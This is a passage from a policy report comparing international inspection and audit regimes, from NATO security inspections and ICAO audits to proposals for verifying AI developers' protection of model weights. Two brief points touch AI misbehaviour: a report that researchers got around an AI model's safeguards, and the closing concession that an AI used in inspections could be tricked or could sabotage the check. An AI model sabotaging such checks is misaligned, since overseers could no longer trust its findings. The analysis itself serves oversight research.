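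If the sources are right, Portugal's computer security failed because armed forces staff bypassed SICOM, the secure system they were supposed to use. An inspector who examined only SICOM might have found a valid accreditation, an accurate list of users and well-kept logs. The stolen files were on other machines, which may not have been on any list of systems approved for NATO documents, so inspectors might never have examined those machines.

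A competent inspector could have compared registry records with SICOM's log to find documents that had bypassed the system. Suppose a registry's records show 200 electronic documents going to military intelligence in a month, while SICOM's log shows only 120. The other 80 must have travelled some other way. The national security authority could also search ordinary office computers for files containing the words "NATO SECRET", since every genuine match would be a breach. NATO's inspectors would need Portugal's agreement to run such a search, but they could ask when the authority had last done one.

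Inspectors might also have looked at cyber defence spending. Portugal's armed forces had spent only about 30 per cent of their planned budget for it in 2021. That doesn't explain why staff used the wrong lines, but it would have been a reason to look more closely at what the armed forces had left undone.

There is no public record of a NATO inspection of the general staff before the theft. Afterwards, the general staff audited its own computers and identified the ones the documents had come from, according to IT Pro's *Portugal government cyber attack allegedly leaks "hundreds" of classified NATO documents*. Vice-Admiral Gameiro Marques, the official responsible for the security of classified information sent to Portugal, was expected to travel to Brussels to give the NATO Office of Security explanations and guarantees. The content of any guarantees isn't public, and there is no public record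 of a later visit to check them.

### Walter Biot in Italy

On 30 March 2021 Italian police arrested Walter Biot, a navy captain, for passing secret documents to a Russian embassy official in exchange for 5,000 euros. They found a medicine packet containing a memory card with 181 photographs, according to 9colonne's *Navy officer Biot gets 29 years for selling secrets to Russia*. The photographs showed 19 documents. A military prosecutor told the court that some were classified NATO SECRET and one was top secret, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Espionage, asked for life imprisonment for Biot* (2023). The prosecutor also described pictures of Biot photographing his office computer screen with his phone.

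Military and ordinary courts tried Walter Biot separately for different offences. In November 2024 the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, made his military sentence of 29 years and two months final. In May 2026 it upheld a 20-year sentence from the ordinary courts (Maciocchi, *Walter Biot, 20-year sentence for espionage confirmed*).

Biot was an insider, but there is no sign that he administered the security controls. According to *Lo spionaggio militare e il caso Walter Biot* (Bissattini, 2026), Italy's access rules resemble NATO's in requiring a need to know at every classification level and a clearance for every level above the lowest. Shortly after the arrest, the defence minister, Lorenzo Guerini, told parliament that Biot's post authorised him to see classified material. An inspector who compared Biot's clearance with the access list might therefore have found both in order.

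The failure involved both personnel and physical security, because Biot was disloyal and was able to photograph a classified screen with a phone. It isn't public whether his office banned phones, but it either had no ban or didn't enforce one. An inspector could have found this problem by visiting the office and seeing whether anyone asked for the inspector's own phone. Under an enforced ban, Biot could still have leaked documents, but he would have had to copy them more slowly or carry papers out of the building, and a colleague might have noticed.

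The trials revealed little about the security controls. In 2024 the Court of Cassation accepted that Biot had damaged the credibility of Italy's internal systems for controlling classified documents, and left civil courts to set the compensation. That finding doesn't identify a faulty procedure. The documents stayed secret, and the court has ruled that reliable witnesses may testify to the subject of such documents without disclosing their contents. There is no public record of a NATO inspection of Biot's workplace before or after his arrest.

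### Why known leaks can't measure the inspections

Counter-intelligence officers, American intelligence and the Italian police uncovered these leaks, and no inspector is known to have done so. This is weak evidence that inspections don't work, because when an inspector finds a fault in time, the leak never happens and nobody outside hears about it. A list of known leaks contains only the cases that inspections failed to prevent, so even very good inspectors would seem ineffective if judged by it.

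The number of leaks is also a poor guide to how many faults inspectors have corrected. In a hypothetical example, 20 registries each have a serious fault, and each fault has a 10 per cent chance of causing a public leak. The chance of exactly one public leak is about 27 per cent if the inspectors correct none of the faults, and about 33 per cent if they correct 15. An outsider who sees one leak can therefore hardly tell whether the inspectors corrected 15 faults or none.

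The count also depends on how good a country is at catching spies. Estonia looks worse than an ally that has never exposed a spy, but that ally may have failed to find one. Because Simm went undetected for 13 years, his arrest in 2008 was partly evidence about vetting in 1995. Security may have improved or deteriorated a lot by the time a leak comes to light.

NATO's inspection reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who was at fault. The inspectors may never have visited the Portuguese general staff, which would suggest that they chose the wrong sites. They may have visited and missed the insecure lines, which would suggest a weakness in their methods. Or they may have reported the problem and Portugal may have done nothing, in which case the inspection worked and the follow-up failed.

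NATO itself could learn more, because it has its damage report on Simm and presumably still has the earlier assessment of Estonia's system. It could check which weaknesses in the damage report its experts had noticed before Estonia joined. Doing the same for a dozen leaks would show what kinds of fault its inspectors tend to miss, but not how many leaks they had prevented.

An inspectorate could also measure how well its inspectors find faults, without waiting for a leak, by sending two teams to the same sites and not letting them compare notes. Suppose one team finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The first team has found 8 of the second team's 10 faults, or 80 per cent. If it found the same share of all the faults, its 12 are 80 per cent of a total of about 15. The two teams together found 14, so they probably missed about one. This estimate of missed faults is too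 low when some faults are hidden from both teams, as Simm's spying probably would have been from two teams visiting Tallinn in 2005.

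## Other international audits of national oversight

Governments also let outsiders check how they protect EU secrets, supervise airlines, guard nuclear material and spend NATO's money. The EU's inspections most resemble NATO's, and their results are almost as secret. The other systems leave more of a public record, so readers can see whether anyone corrected the faults.

### EU visits to member states

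The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member governments meet, adopted minimum rules in 2013, and EU inspectors check member states against them. In 2023, for example, inspectors visited Czech registries. Each year the Council approves the next year's programme of visits on the recommendation of its security committee.

Under *The organisation of security in the Council*, an article of the 2013 rules, officials assess a member state "jointly and in agreement with" its national security authority, so access depends on consent. The two sides agree on the dates and a detailed programme. But the rules also provide that the team should have access to any place where staff handle EU classified information, particularly registries and computer terminals. Paragraph 9(f) of NATO's policy contains no such provision.

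In 2011, the EU article headed *The organisation of security in the Council* provided for an "annual inspection programme" in member states. The 2013 version, under the same heading, uses a softer term for these inspections, assessment visits. There is no public evidence that the visits became less strict.

Unlike NATO, the EU has released its inspectors' questions. The Council of the EU's *Security inspection checklist* (2012) ranges from the national law on classified information to whether registry clerks may write in a logbook in pencil. Several questions test the national authority's own supervision:

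- how often it inspects, and when it last did so;
- whether anyone has corrected the faults in earlier reports;
- whether the officials who spot-check top secret documents are independent;
- how many breaches occurred in the past year, and how many of them organisations handled internally without reporting them to the authority.

The last question is useful because it can expose gaps in an authority's supervision. If a country had 40 known breaches and its authority heard about only five, the authority couldn't be supervising the other 35, however well it dealt with the five. The checklist is only a guide, which inspectors adapt to each visit, but it is probably the best public indication of what NATO's inspectors also ask.

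After a visit, the national authority checks the draft report for factual errors. The report then goes to the security committee, where every member state can read it, unless the authority asks the EU to withhold it. Under NATO's rule, by contrast, the inspectors' office decides what the committee sees. The number of states that have asked the EU to withhold a report isn't public.

States outside the EU can't keep their reports from the committee. EU rules also require a follow-up visit to verify these states' corrections, but don't require one for member states. North Macedonia, for example, received joint teams from the Council's security office and the European Commission, the EU's executive. An interested national authority from a member state could send an official to join, according to the Directorate for Security of Classified Information's *The EU Council General Secretariat Security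 Office (GSCSO)*.

The rules on visits set no penalty for a member state, and the EU publishes no figures on how many faults states correct. Member governments may know more, because they receive regular reports on the lessons from visits. A June 2026 list of Council of the EU documents also includes a report on incidents and compromises in 2025. With both kinds of report, governments could check whether the faults inspectors find are the ones that later lead to losses.

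The Council of the EU's *Decisión (UE) 2025/1540 del Consejo* (2025) amended the EU's 2013 rules in July 2025, and the security committee endorsed a replacement for them that November. The public version of the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025) omits the entire text, so readers can't tell from it whether states would keep the right to withhold their reports. Lawyers and linguists were due to finalise the wording on 8 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026).

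### ICAO's aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits how governments supervise aviation. Like NATO's inspections, these audits review a national system. The auditors focus more on whether the national authority would notice an incompetent pilot than on whether a particular pilot is competent.

The standards come from the annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's safety audits were voluntary at first, but in 1998 its members agreed to make them compulsory from the following year. Each state signs a memorandum with ICAO that sets the terms on which auditors may visit.

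Auditors work through several hundred questions, such as whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors for the airlines it supervises. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The state then has to submit a plan for correcting whatever was unsatisfactory.

The worldwide average score rose from about 60 per cent in the early 2010s to just under 70 per cent a decade later. NATO's inspections lack such a measure of outcome, but the rise may overstate the audits' effect. A state that has corrected its faults has good reason to ask ICAO to return and raise its score, while one whose aviation authority has deteriorated can wait for the next audit. States also tend to do better on having the right laws than on having enough qualified staff or resolving known safety problems, since it is easier to pass a law than to pay inspectors enough to keep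 them from joining an airline.

Even a real rise in scores wouldn't prove that the audits had made flying safer. A country that gets richer can afford both more inspectors and newer aircraft, so its score could rise and its accident rate fall without either causing the other.

ICAO originally kept most of the audit results from the public. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that by March 2008 ICAO would publish the results for every state that consented. It would also name the states that refused, which made refusing itself embarrassing.

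If ICAO finds an immediate danger that a state doesn't quickly resolve, it publishes a "significant safety concern". It can't fine the state or ground its airlines, so other governments decide how to respond. In 2015 it found that Thailand's authority had not properly certified the country's airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority and put its airlines through certification again, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, a little over two years after publishing it.

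Since 2002, ICAO has also audited aviation security, meaning protection against hijackers and bombers. It shares information about the results with other member governments but doesn't publish them in detail, because a description of a badly guarded airport would help an attacker.

The EU also publishes its own summary for aviation security. The European Commission must report every year on how the common rules are working, most recently in its *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026).

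### American ratings of foreign aviation authorities

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign aviation authorities on its own. It began doing so in the early 1990s, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island in January 1990, killing 73 people. The FAA applies ICAO's standards, which makes it harder for a foreign government to complain that the United States is imposing its own rules.

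FAA officials visit the foreign authority and examine its laws, staff, licensing and supervision of airlines, and do not inspect the airlines themselves. A government can refuse the visit, but the FAA can rate the country without its cooperation, and the country's airlines want to fly to the United States or sell seats on American airlines' flights.

The FAA publishes a rating of Category 1 if the authority meets the standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American routes under closer inspection, but can't add new ones or carry an American airline's code on their flights.

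| Country | Downgraded | Restored | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | July 2010 | December 2010 | 4 months |
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 1 year 2 months |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | 9 years 4 months |
| Malaysia | November 2019 | October 2022 | 2 years 11 months |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 2 years 4 months |

India's regulator had too few full-time inspectors. The cabinet approved 75 more posts days before the downgrade, when the government already knew of the FAA's objections. The shortage was not new, so the timing suggests that the assessment prompted the decision.

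Thailand took much longer to satisfy the FAA, although it had resolved ICAO's most urgent concern by 2017. This is possibly because Thai Airways had ended its last American route shortly before the downgrade, so the FAA's penalty did little harm to Thai airlines, while the restrictions in Japan and South Korea did far more. The comparison is only suggestive, because ICAO and the FAA weren't demanding exactly the same corrections and the pandemic delayed much else in aviation.

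Mexico regained its FAA safety rating within months in 2010 and lost it again eleven years later. It had corrected enough problems to pass, but those corrections didn't keep its aviation authority up to standard. A one-off assessment gives countries an incentive to prepare for the examination, so the FAA has to keep another downgrade possible if it wants the improvement to last.

One objection to this system is that the United States has a commercial interest in the ratings, because a downgrade stops foreign airlines from adding flights that would compete with American ones. Using an international standard limits the scope for abuse, as do ICAO's audits of the same authorities, including the FAA. But a country that thinks its rating is unfair still has to persuade the FAA to change it.

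### American visits to nuclear sites

The United States has much less leverage over nuclear material that it has already exported. For decades it supplied uranium to foreign reactors under cooperation agreements. American teams visit some of the sites that hold this uranium and compare their guards, fences, alarms and procedures with International Atomic Energy Agency guidelines.

In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined these visits in *U.S. Agencies Have Limited Ability to Account for, Monitor, and Evaluate the Security of U.S. Nuclear Material Overseas*. It counted 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. The sites met the guidelines on 27 visits and failed on 21. The agencies could not find the reports for the other seven.

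Excluding the seven unknown results, the sites passed 56 per cent of the time. The teams didn't choose sites at random, so this rate can't be applied to all foreign sites. They also hadn't systematically visited the countries with the most dangerous material. Because the teams hadn't promptly returned to the sites that failed, the agencies couldn't tell how many of the 21 failures had led to improvements.

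This is partly because the agreements don't give American officials a right to enter the sites where the material is held. They generally oblige the partner to protect the material adequately and to consult the United States about it. A team needs the host's permission for each visit, and its findings go to the two governments. The United States can refuse to license further exports to a country with poor security. It has far less influence over a country whose reactor already holds all the uranium it needs, although it has persuaded many countries to send back their most dangerous material.

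The agencies also lacked a complete list of the material to be protected. In 1993 they could verify the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium abroad, or less than 7 per cent. Highly enriched uranium can be used in weapons. Most of the rest was presumably where it should have been, but inspectors couldn't visit stores that were missing from the list. GAO recommended regular inventory checks, but the agencies generally disagreed, arguing that the checks were unnecessary.

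### NATO's financial auditors

NATO's financial audits are much more open. The International Board of Auditors for NATO examines the accounts of 22 NATO bodies every year, using the standards of national audit offices. Its six members come from different countries and answer only to the North Atlantic Council. Each serves one non-renewable four-year term, so they have little to gain from a lenient report.

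A body under audit can comment on the draft, and the Board prints any formal comments with its own reply. The Council then normally approves the unclassified reports for publication. In one published report, for example, the Board found that a French pipeline organisation had let a private company commit and spend NATO money that only a NATO manager should have controlled, including 82.9 million euros for operations and maintenance in 2023.

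The Board also checks whether each body has acted on earlier recommendations. The International Military Staff had closed all of its earlier recommendations (NATO, 2025), while an organisation in liquidation still had two open (NATO, 2026). If a recommendation is more than three years old, the body has to give the Council a plan with dates for carrying it out.

This follow-up appears to work. The number of recommendations more than three years old fell from 19 in the 2021 audits to 10 in 2022 and 5 in 2023, according to NATO's *IBAN Report on Main Findings from the 2023 Financial Statements Audits* (2025). Part of the fall may be due to how age is counted, because the count restarts when the auditors replace an old recommendation with a new one.

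NATO's *IBAN Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025) gives a headline figure of 99 per cent for earlier recommendations that were closed or in progress by the next audit. That figure depends heavily on the choice of measure, because "in progress" can mean that an audited body has merely started. In the audits of the 2023 accounts, 48 earlier recommendations were closed and 35 remained active. Of the 48 closed, the audited bodies had carried out 37, the auditors had replaced eight, and three no longer applied. The bodies had therefore fully carried out 37 of 83 recommendations, or about 45 per cent.

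New faults meanwhile appeared faster than the bodies fixed old ones, and active recommendations rose from 82 to 98 in a year. Auditors give a qualified opinion on compliance when they find significant breaches of the financial rules. One body received such an opinion in 2021, three did in 2022 and six did in 2023.

The opinions on the accounts themselves look much better, with 21 of 22 clean in 2023. But 11 bodies had submitted corrected accounts, mostly after the auditors found serious errors that would otherwise have led to qualified opinions. The Board began accepting corrected accounts in 2006 to help bodies with new accounting standards, and had meant to phase out the practice. It gets errors corrected, but it also lets a body rely on the auditors to find its mistakes. An inspectorate that lets its hosts fix every fault before the final report would have the same problem.

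The Board also audits what member states spend on projects in NATO's common investment programme. In 2024 it issued 60 opinions on such spending by states, NATO agencies and commands, and half contained reservations. In March 2026 the Council published a report on these audits and on the follow-up of earlier recommendations (NATO's *Rapport du Collège international des auditeurs externes de l'OTAN (IBAN)* (2026)). Member states therefore accept that NATO may publish criticism of how they handle its money, but they do not accept this for their protection of classified information.

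Even in this well-established system, 39 per cent of auditor posts were vacant at the end of 2024, partly because security clearances take so long. The Board scheduled only 12 per cent of acceptable requests for investment audits within a year, against a target of 90 per cent.

### Which features go with corrected faults

| System | Standard | Basis for access | Who sees the results | Penalty | Measured outcome |
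|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU visits to member states | EU minimum security rules | Yearly programme; visits by agreement | Other members, unless the state objects | None in the rules on visits | None published |
| ICAO safety audits | Annexes to the Chicago Convention | Compulsory programme; memorandum with each state | The public | Published safety concern; other states may restrict flights | Average score up from about 60% to just under 70% in a decade |
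| FAA assessments | ICAO standards | Consent, under commercial pressure | The public, as a rating | No new routes or shared flight codes | Four countries regained their rating after 4 months to over 9 years; one lost it twice |
| US nuclear site visits | International Atomic Energy Agency guidelines | Consent for each visit | The two governments | Refusal of future exports | Sites met the guidelines on 27 of 55 visits |
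| NATO's financial auditors | NATO's financial rules | Mandate from the North Atlantic Council | The public, after Council approval | Qualified opinion; action plan for old faults | Recommendations over three years old down from 19 to 5 |

The outcomes in the last column measure different things, so they can't rank the five systems. They do allow some cautious comparisons.

Corrections are best documented where the same outsiders return and decide whether a fault is gone. NATO's auditors do this every year, and almost none of their oldest recommendations remain open. The American nuclear teams often didn't go back, and the US government couldn't say what had happened at the sites that failed. But a NATO agency is also easier to correct than a foreign government, and a bookkeeping error is easier to fix than a badly sited reactor. Return visits are associated with corrections, but the evidence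 doesn't show how many of the corrections they caused.

Penalties seem to work best when they hurt someone with influence over the government. An airline that can't open a new route will complain to its transport minister, who can find money for more inspectors. A state that loses access to future uranium exports may have nobody to complain if its reactor is already fully fuelled. India and Thailand fit this explanation, but they are only two cases, and they differed in wealth, in the faults they had to correct and in how much their airlines needed the American market.

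The effect of publicity is the hardest to isolate, because the systems that publish their findings also tend to have follow-up or commercial penalties. ICAO could test it better than anyone else, because it audits the same states for safety and security but publishes the safety results and restricts the security results. If states correct safety faults much faster than security faults, publicity may be part of the reason, though the two kinds of fault also differ in cost and difficulty. Outsiders can't make the comparison without the restricted results.

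An inspectorate can also close many faults without improving the system that produces them. NATO's bodies cleared their oldest recommendations while the number of bodies with serious compliance problems rose, and Mexico passed its reassessment but later failed again. To detect this, inspectors would have to record how often closed faults recur, which none of the figures in the table measures.

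## National oversight of AI developers' security, and proposals for checking it between states

NATO's inspectors visit a national security authority that has minimum rules to apply and a legal right to inspect the companies it supervises. A foreign reviewer of AI oversight at the end of 2026 would find only parts of this arrangement. None of the four jurisdictions below has an authority publicly known both to set detailed rules for protecting model weights and to inspect developers' premises for compliance.

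| Jurisdiction | Closest body | Published security rule for weights | Right to enter a developer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; National Security Agency | None | None in the 2026 executive order |
| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office | "Adequate" cybersecurity, plus a voluntary code | No express right; can demand documents and access to models |
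| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Voluntary code only | None; works by agreement |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | General rules on networks and data | Can inspect AI services; providers must cooperate |

### The United States

President Trump set the US federal approach on 2 June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. They may also decline, because the order bars using the scheme to create a compulsory licence or permit.

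The order lists theft by adversaries as a concern, but it sets no standard for protecting model weights and gives nobody the right to inspect a data centre. Its conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the access that companies give the government, so they seem to protect the companies from careless officials.

The administration finalised the details of its framework in August but had not released them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). They were still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what outsiders didn't know, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A foreign reviewer would need to know that before asking for anything else. American open-weight models are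 reportedly exempt, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. The exemption makes sense for preventing theft, because anyone can already download the weights, but not for preventing misuse.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI are among the companies that agreed, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A reviewer would learn little from these tests about who could copy a model, because they mainly measure what it can do.

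In June the government used a much stronger power, export controls. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, saying the company needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or transfer them to foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had found a way around the safeguards that could have exposed the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) also reported that officials worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned.

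So the US government can stop a developer within days. But the letter concerned one company and the misuse of its models, and it set no standing rule on theft that a reviewer could check compliance with. Under a similar letter, even showing a model to a foreign inspector in California could require an export licence.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. These checks end at the company's own board, whereas NATO's run from a control officer up to the state and then to Brussels. The accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

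Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill on 18 September that would give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release. The agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, not whether they were protected from theft. The bill had not reached a floor vote when Mills wrote. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee to work through its text in August, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have the government define hazard levels and place independent examiners inside AI companies, as it does at large banks and nuclear plants. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still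 urging Washington to stop treating the labs' security as a private business decision.

Individual US states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of these developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and their own staff. The law lets companies design their own precautions and allows government bodies to verify their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law.

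California's law, as the legislature passed it in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's model and no one was hurt, the company would have no duty under that heading to report the theft. By contrast, an American contractor that holds NATO documents has to report even a suspected loss.

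The Illinois law comes closest to NATO's industrial rules. From 1 January 2027 it will require large developers to have safeguards against the theft of model weights, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Mills adds that the law provides for third-party audits. At the end of 2026, a reviewer could therefore read the rule but not yet see it in practice.

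### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU imposes the clearest legal duty on AI developers. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies with general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so a reviewer arriving that December would have only a few months of enforcement to examine.

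A code of practice from July 2025 sets more detailed requirements for the companies that sign it. They have to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They also have to keep an internal register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. An inspector could check that each entry matches an actual copy and that each copy found is listed, as in a NATO registry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

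Most of the companies with the strongest models are American, and the models' weights may never enter Europe. The AI Office therefore checks another country's developers directly. A review of a national system would instead assess how well the home government supervises its developers.

The Act also excludes AI systems solely for military, defence or national security use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions in other countries and noted that governments often don't publish their rules for this area. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a government has unpublished rules or none at all. A company might guard the same model weights under a public rule for its commercial customers and a secret one for a defence ministry.

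Britain relies on cooperation, because its AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and tests models that developers choose to share. The institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024. In January 2025 the government also published a voluntary code under which developers should identify, track and protect their AI assets. A foreign reviewer would find capable technical staff in London, but any company could refuse those staff entry.

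In China, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under measures in force since August 2023, regulators can inspect these services, and providers must explain their training data and how their algorithms work. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. But "security" here largely means control over the content models produce for the public, and the 2023 measures don't mention weights. Developers must also follow China's general laws on network and data security. Several of them, including DeepSeek, publish model weights, so theft of those weights is a concern only before release.

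*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index from November, already grades countries on some of this. It considers whether a country has an official evaluation or certification scheme, whether the country requires supervision of AI systems after release, and whether an authority has published conclusions on particular systems since 2024. The assessors rely on public searches, so they can establish that a scheme exists, but they could give a high score to a weak inspectorate that presents itself well online.

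### RAND's five security levels

Reviewers of these authorities would need a common standard. The best-known candidate is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels according to the kinds of attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Type of attack | Approximate scale of the attack |
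|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

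Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and recommended preliminary benchmarks for each security level. Inspectors would need benchmarks because they cannot observe a security level directly. Two competent inspectors could disagree about whether a data centre would stop ten professional criminals, whereas a NATO inspector can establish a breach by finding a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance that is eight years old.

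The RAND report also has no equivalent of the duty to inspect that NATO's rules give national authorities. Its levels could supply the content of a security directive, but a state could adopt SL3 and never send anyone to check that developers meet it.

None of the four jurisdictions has made RAND's security levels compulsory in its published national or EU-wide rules. A March 2025 draft of the EU's code named SL3 as the minimum. The final text dropped the level but kept the kinds of attacker that SL3 corresponds to, non-state outsiders and insiders. Some companies have adopted RAND's terms, as Google DeepMind did in its February 2025 safety framework.

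*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the first revision of a standard meant to turn SL5, the top of the scale, into requirements for AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a US national programme to reach that level. Security in practice can be much weaker. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

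RAND also concluded that protecting the weights isn't enough. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that make models better, which a thief could learn from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It lists 44 ways to steal them and adds five more levels, but it calls this framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. An inspector who traced every copy of a model could still miss an engineer who told a rival how to build it.

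### Certifying states instead of companies

The published proposal closest to a review of national systems comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which describes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to their national regulators. The organization's assessors would check whether a state had adopted the international standards in law and could reliably enforce them. They would probably also judge results, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it assesses how well countries fight money laundering.

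Security is part of the standards they sketch. A state would have to license three things:

- the development and use of models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ computing operations, with measures against unauthorised copying of weights;
- the companies that train such models, which would have to demonstrate that their systems are secure;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which would need strong cybersecurity and could not serve unlicensed developers.

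The first threshold is a hundred times lower than California's, although Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it over time. International assessors would deal mainly with the regulator, so a company's secrets would mostly stay with its own government. Small states that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies directly, but would impose any penalties themselves. In those countries the organisation would certify a system that depended partly on its own monitoring, though separate branches would do the two jobs.

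If a state failed certification, certified states would ban imports of products that relied on its AI, and could refuse to sell it chips. In the stricter version, a state would have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. The penalties would then apply unless governments acted to stop them, whereas under most treaties governments have to act to impose a penalty. NATO's Council, by contrast, cannot penalize a state without that state's consent.

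Trager and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their proposal. States might use the monitoring to learn a rival's technology, as observers believe happened with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. If one large market left the stricter version, others might follow until that version collapsed. The proposal also excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

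It also assumed that the leading states would soon have national regimes based on licensing or something similar. The United States is still far from having one. Its order of June 2026 explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, and assessors would have no federal licensing system to certify.

### Checking agreements between rivals

Most of the proposals from 2025 and 2026 are for verifying what a state does with its computing power, on the assumption that it may cheat. Under the approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of large computing clusters followed the rules and that nobody was running undeclared clusters. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and describes six largely independent sources of evidence.

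| Source of evidence | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what the chips did | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the declared work can't account for | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
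| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Hard for third parties to verify |

The three verification methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. The technical ones could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress, and many of the devices didn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues warned that verification could itself expose sensitive information or concentrate power. They suggested treating refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that the verification equipment made possible.

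Here the security of the weights is mainly a condition for letting inspectors in, whereas a NATO-style review would inspect that security itself. Weight security is more central in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper describes keeping a model's weights at a few monitored sites as the most promising way to oversee every use of the model, with protection that would hold even if the developer tried to subvert it. It recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. It expects any near-term agreement to depend on low-tech methods, since much of the technology isn't ready.

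Ordinary inspections are one such method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as possible now, but they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites earlier work by Miles Brundage and colleagues, who judged that the most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, was not yet feasible.

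*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes stationing full-time auditors inside selected organisations to address the lack of continuous monitoring, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. An AI system would search each organisation's code for banned research and show human inspectors only the relevant findings. The paper concedes that inspectors might struggle to confirm that every search took place, that someone could trick the AI, and that the AI could sabotage the check.

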